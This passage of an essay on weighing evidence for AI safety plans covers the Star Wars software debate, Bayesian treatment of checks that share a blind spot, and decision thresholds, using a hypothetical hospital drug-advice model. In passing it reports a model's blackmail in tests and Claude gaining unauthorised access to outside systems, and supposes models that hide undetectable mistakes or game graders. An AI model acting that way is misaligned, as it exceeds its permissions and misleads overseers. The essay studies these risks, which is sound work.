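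He also explained why engineers get less warning from software than from a bridge. A small change in the load on a bridge causes a small change in how far it bends, so engineers can learn a lot from a few measurements. But a program can behave completely differently when its input changes slightly, so its success in one case is weak evidence that it will work in the next.

One of several replies that August in Neumann's *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (1985), an email digest, came from Martin Moore, who had written most of the software for the central computer of a system at Cape Canaveral that destroys rockets when they go off course. Nobody could fully test the system without blowing up a missile on purpose, and a failure could kill thousands of people, but Moore considered the risk acceptably low. His example shows that people rely on systems they can't fully test, but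 not that they are right to, since the estimate of the risk was his own.

The AI pioneer John McCarthy objected that no principle of computer science rules out reliable missile defence software. In his draft notes, *Computing for SDI* (1985), he recommended mathematical proofs about parts of the program and simulations more demanding than a real attack. He also cited AT&T's telephone switching software, which was about as long as the planned missile defence software and worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end.

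Parnas answered that McCarthy was criticising something he had not read. Parnas had said only that nobody could know such a program was free of serious faults, not that nobody could write one. Both men could be right, but someone deciding whether to rely on the system needs an answer to Parnas's point. McCarthy's simulations and proofs would help, but they require assumptions about what the enemy will do. AT&T's engineers had a much better idea of what callers would do, yet even a very good record did not rule out a rare, serious failure. According to Littlewood and Strigini, American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

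Starting small had problems too. Jim Horning, a computer scientist who visited the panel, wrote in Neumann's digest that each tenfold increase in a program's size seems to bring new problems. He concluded that experiments with million-line programs could not ensure success with ten million lines. Someone at the meeting suggested putting the software into orbit five or ten years before the weapons to watch how it behaved. The objection was that this would not test the parts that mattered most in a war.

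In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, largely sided with Parnas. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* quotes the office's conclusion that the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time it was used against a Soviet attack. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* said the office was wrong about the software and about how easily Soviet jamming could disrupt the system's communications. Halpern, another critic of Parnas, argued that software is unusually easy to test and repair because the same input under the same conditions always gives the same output. That helps with inputs the testers have tried, but Parnas worried about those an enemy would choose. The United States never built the full system, so nobody found out whether it would have worked.

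### Learning by trial and correction

Parnas thought that software becomes reliable only through repairs in the field. The military flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and he described debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. Supporters of trial and correction in AI safety can likewise argue that developers don't need a plan that is right from the start if they release systems gradually and fix each problem as it appears.

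The blackmail tests support this view. They revealed a problem in a fictional setting, where it harmed nobody. Kutasov and colleagues traced it largely to a gap in the safety training, which had consisted mostly of conversations, while the tests let the model use tools and act on its own. Anthropic changed its training, and its later models behaved much better.

But people can only correct a failure if they notice it. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* warns that people may find it hard to tell whether they have reduced the danger from AI. In 2026 Anthropic used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The agents missed some of the relevant records. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for outside reviewers, and found a fourth case,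 from January.

Repairs also become less effective over time. In one set of test data from Littlewood and Strigini, about twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. Testers find the most frequent faults first, so soon only rare ones remain. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and eventually the next repair may be as likely to harm a program as to improve it.

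The two sides disagree mainly about whether smaller failures with the same cause will come before serious ones. If they do, people can learn from the smaller ones in time. Parnas's missile defence had no such warning stage, and an AI system that behaves well only while people can still correct it would not have one either. The blackmail tests are evidence that some warnings come early, but they can't show how many dangers come without warning.

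For the admission penalty, a hospital could have pharmacists check a random sample of the model's answers and report any mistakes the model had left off its lists. The developers could then use half of these mistakes to improve the training and keep the other half as a hidden test of whether the improvement extends to other cases. They cannot correct mistakes that the pharmacists also miss.

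## Combining the results and deciding what to do

Suppose the admission penalty has passed a counterexample search, a practical attack, peer review and a small trial on ordinary questions, and a hospital is deciding whether to use it. The decision depends on how likely the plan is to be sound, given these four results, and on what the hospital would lose if it is not.

### Four passes and one blind spot

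In this illustrative example, the plan starts with a 2 per cent chance of being sound, which is within the range estimated from similar past proposals. Passing the search has a likelihood ratio of 4, passing the attack 6, passing the review 2 and passing the trial 3. If the checks are independent, the ratios multiply to 144. The starting odds of 1 to 49 then become 144 to 49, or a chance of about 75 per cent.

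The checks are independent if an unsound plan that has passed one is no more likely than any other unsound plan to pass the next. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 plans are sound and that sound plans pass every check. A quarter of the 9,800 unsound plans pass the search, a sixth of those pass the attack, half of those pass the review, and a third of those pass the trial. About 68 unsound plans then pass all four checks, along with the 200 sound ones.

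Now suppose that 10 per cent of unsound plans have a flaw that none of the four checks can detect. This could happen if the model learned, under the admission penalty, to list only the mistakes that specialists would recognise. All 980 of these plans pass every check. The checks work as before on the other 8,820 unsound plans and let 61 through. In total, 1,041 unsound plans survive, so the chance that a surviving plan is sound is only 16 per cent.

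| Last check passed | Unsound plans left, independent checks | Chance that the plan is sound | Unsound plans left, 980 with a hidden flaw | Chance that the plan is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,800 | 2% | 9,800 | 2% |
| Counterexample search | 2,450 | 8% | 3,185 | 6% |
| Practical attack | 408 | 33% | 1,348 | 13% |
| Peer review | 204 | 50% | 1,164 | 15% |
| Small trial | 68 | 75% | 1,041 | 16% |

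The same result in likelihood ratios is

share of unsound plans that pass = 0.1 + 0.9/144 = 0.10625

combined likelihood ratio = 1/0.10625 ≈ 9.4

More checks of the same kind shrink only the second term, 0.9/144. Even if that term fell to zero, the share would still be 0.1 and the ratio would be 10. The odds therefore cannot exceed 10 to 49, a probability of about 17 per cent, however many more checks of this kind the plan passes.

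Nobody knows what share of real unsound plans have such a flaw. If the share is 1 per cent, four passes raise the chance that the plan is sound to 55 per cent. If it is 50 per cent, they raise that chance to only 4 per cent.

### When every result is good

Extra passes can count against a plan. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, used a police line-up as an example. In experiments, witnesses picked a guilty suspect about half the time, and the team estimated that they would pick an innocent one about 13 per cent of the time. Suppose that in 1 per cent of line-ups something draws attention to the suspect, so that 90 per cent of witnesses choose that person, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence start equally likely, no number of unanimous witnesses can then make guilt 95 per cent certain.

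If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased in this way, ten witnesses who all pick the same person are weaker evidence than three who do. Honest witnesses often fail to recognise the right person, so agreement among all ten suggests that something is wrong with the line-up. Gunn and colleagues point out that courts under ancient Jewish law similarly acquitted a defendant on a capital charge if every judge voted to convict.

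The admission penalty could produce the same pattern. Suppose sound plans pass each check only nine times in ten because the tests are noisy, while plans with the hidden flaw always pass because the model has learned to do whatever testers reward. With the other figures unchanged, the chance that the plan is sound is 11 per cent after four passes and about 5 per cent after twelve. A funder who sees a perfect record on noisy tests should therefore ask whether a flawed plan would be more likely than a sound one to produce it.

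### Why a different check is worth more than a repeated one

Suppose the funder can pay for one more round of checking. If the plan passed, repeating all four checks with new people would raise the chance that it is sound from 16 to just under 17 per cent. A new check that catches two-thirds of the hidden flaws, and no other flaws, would raise it to 34 per cent. In this example, even a new check that catches only one in fifteen hidden flaws would raise the chance more than any number of repeats.

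A trial with planted mistakes, or one in a simulated world, might be a different kind of check on the admission penalty. A second panel of similar specialists, or ten more papers by copies of one AI model, would be closer to repeating an earlier check. Bowkis and colleagues expect such copies to share errors.

Even if nobody knows how much two checks overlap, you can calculate the best and worst cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, describe confidence in a claim as the share of possible problems that the evidence has ruled out. Suppose each of two checks rules out 49 per cent. If both rule out the same problems, the total is still 49 per cent. If they rule out entirely different ones, it is 98 per cent. If the checks are independent, it is 74 per cent, so someone who assumes independence could be far too confident or not confident enough.

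Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied a more detailed example, in which one argument for a program's safety came from testing and another from a mathematical proof. In a fairly plausible version, adding the proof cut the remaining doubt to a third. But with some other starting beliefs, a successful second argument lowered confidence in the program. This could happen, for example, if both arguments depend on the same specification and suspiciously good results suggest that it contains an error. It is not clear from the study whether real experts hold beliefs that would produce this effect.

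Checks can differ in what they examine or in why they might be wrong. In a mathematical model from Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, two positive reports always supported a hypothesis more strongly when their sources could be unreliable for separate reasons than when they shared a bias. Testing two different consequences of the hypothesis was not always better than testing one consequence twice. A funder should therefore worry less about covering every topic in the plan and more about whether all the checkers could be wrong for the same reason. If the same answer key is used to grade the medical and engineering questions, an error in how it defines a mistake could affect both sets of grades.

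### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

A hospital may never see the separate results. It may be given a safety case that ends in one low figure, such as a 0.01 per cent risk that an unlisted mistake kills a patient during the first year. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a figure like this is the risk only if the argument behind it is correct. The full risk also includes what happens if the argument is flawed:

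P(harm) = P(harm | argument correct) × P(argument correct) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

Suppose the argument has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is 10 per cent. The total risk is 0.01% × 0.99 + 10% × 0.01, or about 0.11 per cent, which is eleven times the figure in the safety case. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. Even if further refinement reduced the safety case's figure to zero, the hospital would still face a risk of 0.1 per cent.

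To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues collected error rates from other kinds of careful work:

- Journals retract few papers, but one statistical model suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.
- Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of the drugs they give.
- About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.
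- Audits of working spreadsheets found errors at a rate of around 88 per cent.

None of these rates is the error rate of safety arguments, and many of the errors would not change a conclusion. Still, the rates make it hard to believe that a long argument has only a one-in-a-million chance of a serious flaw. The theory or model behind a calculation can also be wrong. In 1954 the designers of an American nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

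The paper's main case is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, for example by producing a form of matter that converts everything it touches into more of itself. One influential analysis put that risk below two in a billion per year for a collider at Brookhaven in New York. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed.

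Another team's report on the same collider did contain mistakes. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the team calculated that under one set of assumptions the chance of catastrophe was less than 1 in 5,000, and said this left "a comfortable margin of error". After the physicist Adrian Kent criticised the analysis, the team changed the figure to 1 in 50,000 and said it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable.

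A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Two researchers noticed a gap in the safety case for the Brookhaven collider after it had been running for five years. The case relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people could only ever observe a planet that had survived. They repaired the argument, and their new upper limit on the risk was lower than the old one. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), most of the upper limit on a collider's risk comes from the chance that its safety assessment is wrong, which might be 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. That is reasonable as an upper limit, but the actual risk would be that high only if every flawed assessment led to disaster.

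Ord and colleagues answer the objection that unknown errors could make the true risk lower as well as higher. They agree that this holds for ordinary probabilities, but point out that a risk of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. Another objection is that their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it is harmless. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, dropping the pencil is no more likely to cause a disaster than holding it. They also accept that their own argument might be flawed, but calculate that even if it had a 90 per cent chance of being wrong, it would still justify raising a report's one-in-a-billion estimate about a hundredfold.

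The hardest number to defend is the risk if the argument is flawed. The 10 per cent in the hospital example is a guess, and if it were 0.1 per cent, the total risk would hardly differ from the figure in the safety case. But the hospital can ask the plan's author to estimate this number and explain the estimate. The number should be low if other safeguards would catch the model's mistakes.

A second argument also helps if it could still hold when the first is flawed. Suppose the hospital gets another argument for the same 0.01 per cent figure, also with a 1 per cent chance of being flawed. If the two are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total risk falls from 0.11 to 0.011 per cent. If half of the flaws in the first argument would also spoil the second, the total risk falls only to about 0.06 per cent.

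### How probable is probable enough?

Let p be the chance that the plan is sound, B the benefit of acting on it if it is sound, and L the loss if it is not. Acting gains B with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)L. Rearranging gives

p > L/(L + B)

Doctors have used this kind of threshold since the 1970s to decide when to treat a patient who may have a disease. The loss and benefit differ from one decision to another, so a single plan has several thresholds. These amounts are also illustrative.

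| Decision | Loss if the plan is unsound | Benefit if it is sound | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the plan as an untested idea | £2,000 | £198,000 | 1% |
| Fund a larger trial | £100,000 | £900,000 | 10% |
| Add the plan to existing safeguards | £100,000 | £400,000 | 20% |
| Rely on the plan alone | £99 million | £1 million | 99% |

Publishing takes some of readers' time but can be worthwhile even at the starting figure of 2 per cent. The loss would be much larger if readers might mistake the idea for a finished safeguard, or if the plan explained how to do something dangerous. A larger trial is too expensive at 2 per cent but worthwhile at 16. Moving the pharmacists who check the model's answers to other work, and so relying on the plan alone, would be reckless at either 16 or 75 per cent. Navaie's proposed code for alignment research similarly calls for more evidence when more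 depends on a claim.

Allowing for a hidden flaw changes only the third decision, whether to add the penalty to existing safeguards. Adding it looks well worth the money at 75 per cent, but at 16 per cent the hospital should expect to lose money on it.

A threshold of 99 per cent is hard to meet when a plan has several steps, because each step needs even higher confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of an argument that an AI model would not help people carry out cyberattacks. That part has seven components, and a reader has to be about 99.3 per cent confident in each to be 95 per cent confident in its conclusion. The admission penalty has five steps, so 99 per cent confidence in the whole plan takes about 99.8 per cent confidence in each step. Nobody could honestly claim that much confidence in the step about mistakes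 that nobody can detect.

The threshold also helps decide whether to run another check. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) divides the probability of a disease into three zones. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is low enough, and treat without testing if it is high enough. The test is worth its cost and risks only in the middle zone, because its result can't change what the doctor does in the other two.

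The threshold for the hospital's third decision is a 20 per cent chance, and the plan's chance is now 16 per cent. Repeating the old checks could raise it to 17 per cent at most, so the hospital should not pay to repeat them. The new check catches two-thirds of the hidden flaws, and passing it would raise the chance to 34 per cent. The plan would pass about 47 per cent of the time, and the hospital could then expect to gain about £70,000 by adding the penalty. The new check is therefore worth up to about £33,000. Likewise, a larger trial has the benefit given in the table only if its result could change someone's decision.

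### One safeguard among several

A plan that is too doubtful to use alone can still be useful as an extra safeguard, because other safeguards may work when it fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the extreme cases. If ten safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, the risk is still 10 per cent, the same as with one safeguard.

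They then compared seven methods for making AI systems safe against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in ability or a system that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Three widely studied methods, which train a model on feedback from people, from another AI system or from a weaker model, shared five of the seven weaknesses. Having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, and finding and altering the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, overlapped much less. The only weakness those two methods clearly shared was that a model might apply its training to new situations in a dangerous way.

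Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they base it on their own reading of the research instead of measured failures. It still suggests that the admission penalty would add more to a safeguard that doesn't depend on graders, such as a limit on the doses that the hospital's pumps can deliver, than to the feedback methods that most developers already use. The penalty depends on graders who can recognise mistakes, so it probably shares weaknesses with those methods.

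Suppose the pharmacists miss 10 per cent of the model's dangerous mistakes, and a model trained with the penalty leaves 20 per cent of its dangerous mistakes off its lists. If these failures are independent, 2 per cent of dangerous mistakes get past both safeguards. If the model leaves off every mistake that the pharmacists miss, 10 per cent still get through and the penalty has added nothing. The hospital needs to plant some mistakes and count how many get past both safeguards, because testing each one separately won't show how often they miss the same mistakes.

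An extra safeguard can also weaken the others. If pharmacists check less carefully because the model seems to report its own mistakes, the loss from an unsound plan might rise from £100,000 to £1.6 million. The threshold for adding the penalty would then rise from 20 to 80 per cent. The hospital could limit this effect by having pharmacists check each answer before they see the model's list.

### Rejecting a sound plan

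Sound plans can also fail checks, which the calculation so far has ignored. If each of four independent checks wrongly fails one sound plan in ten, and the funder drops a plan at its first failure, the funder will lose about a third of all sound plans. Adding checks increases that loss. When a plan fails a check, it is often better to find out why before dropping it.

People may overlook the harm of rejecting a sound plan because it is hard to see. When a hospital adopts an unsound plan and patients die, there may be an inquiry, but nobody investigates the deaths that a rejected plan would have prevented. The threshold includes these deaths only if whoever sets B counts the harm that continues without the plan.

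Doctors adjust for this all the time. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria, which can kill quickly, even when it is not very probable, but they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* explains that withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill, which lowers the threshold for treating. It adds that doctors have no agreed method of setting the threshold, although several research groups have tried to measure it.

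### Choosing under a deadline

A deadline can lower the threshold by making the alternative worse. Suppose an epidemic will take a hospital's pharmacists away within a week, and the hospital cannot manage without the AI model's advice. Adding the penalty would cost £100,000 and, if the plan is sound, prevent £2 million of harm. The threshold is then about 5 per cent, so a 16 per cent chance that the plan is sound is enough. The hospital should still treat the model's answers as unchecked.

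But suppose the hospital could stop using the model until the pharmacists return. Then it should compare using the model, with the penalty as its only safeguard, with not using it at all, and the threshold is back near 99 per cent. A doubtful plan may be worth using against a danger that is coming anyway, but having such a plan doesn't justify creating the danger. Anyone facing a deadline should therefore ask whether the danger sets it or somebody has chosen a launch date that they could move.

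If there is time for one more check, the best choice is one that could finish before the deadline and change the decision. The check worth £33,000 to the hospital is not worth running if waiting for the result would cost more than that.

### The case against these numbers

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reviewed twelve methods of calculating confidence in a safety argument. Graydon and Holloway knew of little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice. Most of the inventors had only shown that their method gave a sensible answer in one example, and small changes to the examples often produced absurd answers. In one case, confidence that a list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9 to 0.01 per cent, yet the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90 to 86 per cent.

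Bloomfield and Rushby reply that such results come from applying arithmetic to arguments that nobody should have accepted. In their method, reviewers first look for objections and check the logic, and they calculate only if the argument survives. If the list of hazards were nearly worthless, reviewers would stop before doing any calculation.

This answers many of the examples, but it doesn't show that the resulting numbers are right. One of their own examples looks odd. Testing alone makes an engineer 95 per cent confident in a claim about some software, and a second analysis raises this to 99.5 per cent if it is independent of the testing. The engineer is only 90 per cent sure of that independence, so the method multiplies 99.5 by 0.9 and gets 89.5 per cent. The extra evidence has lowered the engineer's confidence because the method assumes that, without independence, the engineer would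 have no confidence in the claim.

The losses and benefits are open to the same criticism. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) quotes an objection from 1994 that the consequences of stopping a drug trial are so uncertain that putting values on them is "rather speculative". The objection is stronger for a new technology, which is far less familiar than a drug trial. A plan's supporter can also choose these values to get the answer they want, as they can with the reference class.

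Doing without numbers has its own dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, before which people interpreted "fair chance" differently, and the Challenger space shuttle, whose managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk while engineers had serious worries they had not quantified. Expert judgement is unavoidable with or without numbers, as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) accept in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*.

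A sensible compromise is to calculate with a range of inputs and act only on conclusions that hold across the range. In the hospital example, the chance that the plan is sound could be 4, 16 or 55 per cent, depending on how common hidden flaws are. All three figures are far too low to justify relying on the plan alone, so the hospital can reject that option without knowing which is right. More evidence would help it decide whether to add the penalty to existing safeguards, because that decision does depend on the figure.

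### Judging the plan without a calculation

Putting a number on confidence can be useful even if nobody trusts the final number. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to do this credibly, but they think that trying can improve a safety case because it makes people look closely at each doubt. A table of which checks could reveal which flaws gives much of the same benefit. The table below is for the admission penalty.

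| Possible flaw | Counterexample search | Practical attack | Peer review | Trial on ordinary questions | Planted mistakes or simulated world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graders punish some true admissions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| The model has learned a few stock apologies | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Users ignore long lists | Perhaps | No | Yes | Only if users take part | No |
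| The model leaves out mistakes that nobody can detect | Can suggest it but not confirm it | No | Can suggest it but not confirm it | No | Perhaps |

The last row shows, without any arithmetic, that good results in the first four columns would barely change how likely that flaw is, so the next check should come from the fifth. Someone other than the plan's author should fill in the table before the results arrive. Even a table with no gaps can't rule out a flaw that nobody has thought of.

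The hospital can also start with uses it can reverse. It could show the model's lists to pharmacists on one ward after they have made their own checks, and compare the two for three months. If the model keeps leaving out mistakes the pharmacists find, the hospital can switch the lists off the same day, and no patient will have depended on them.
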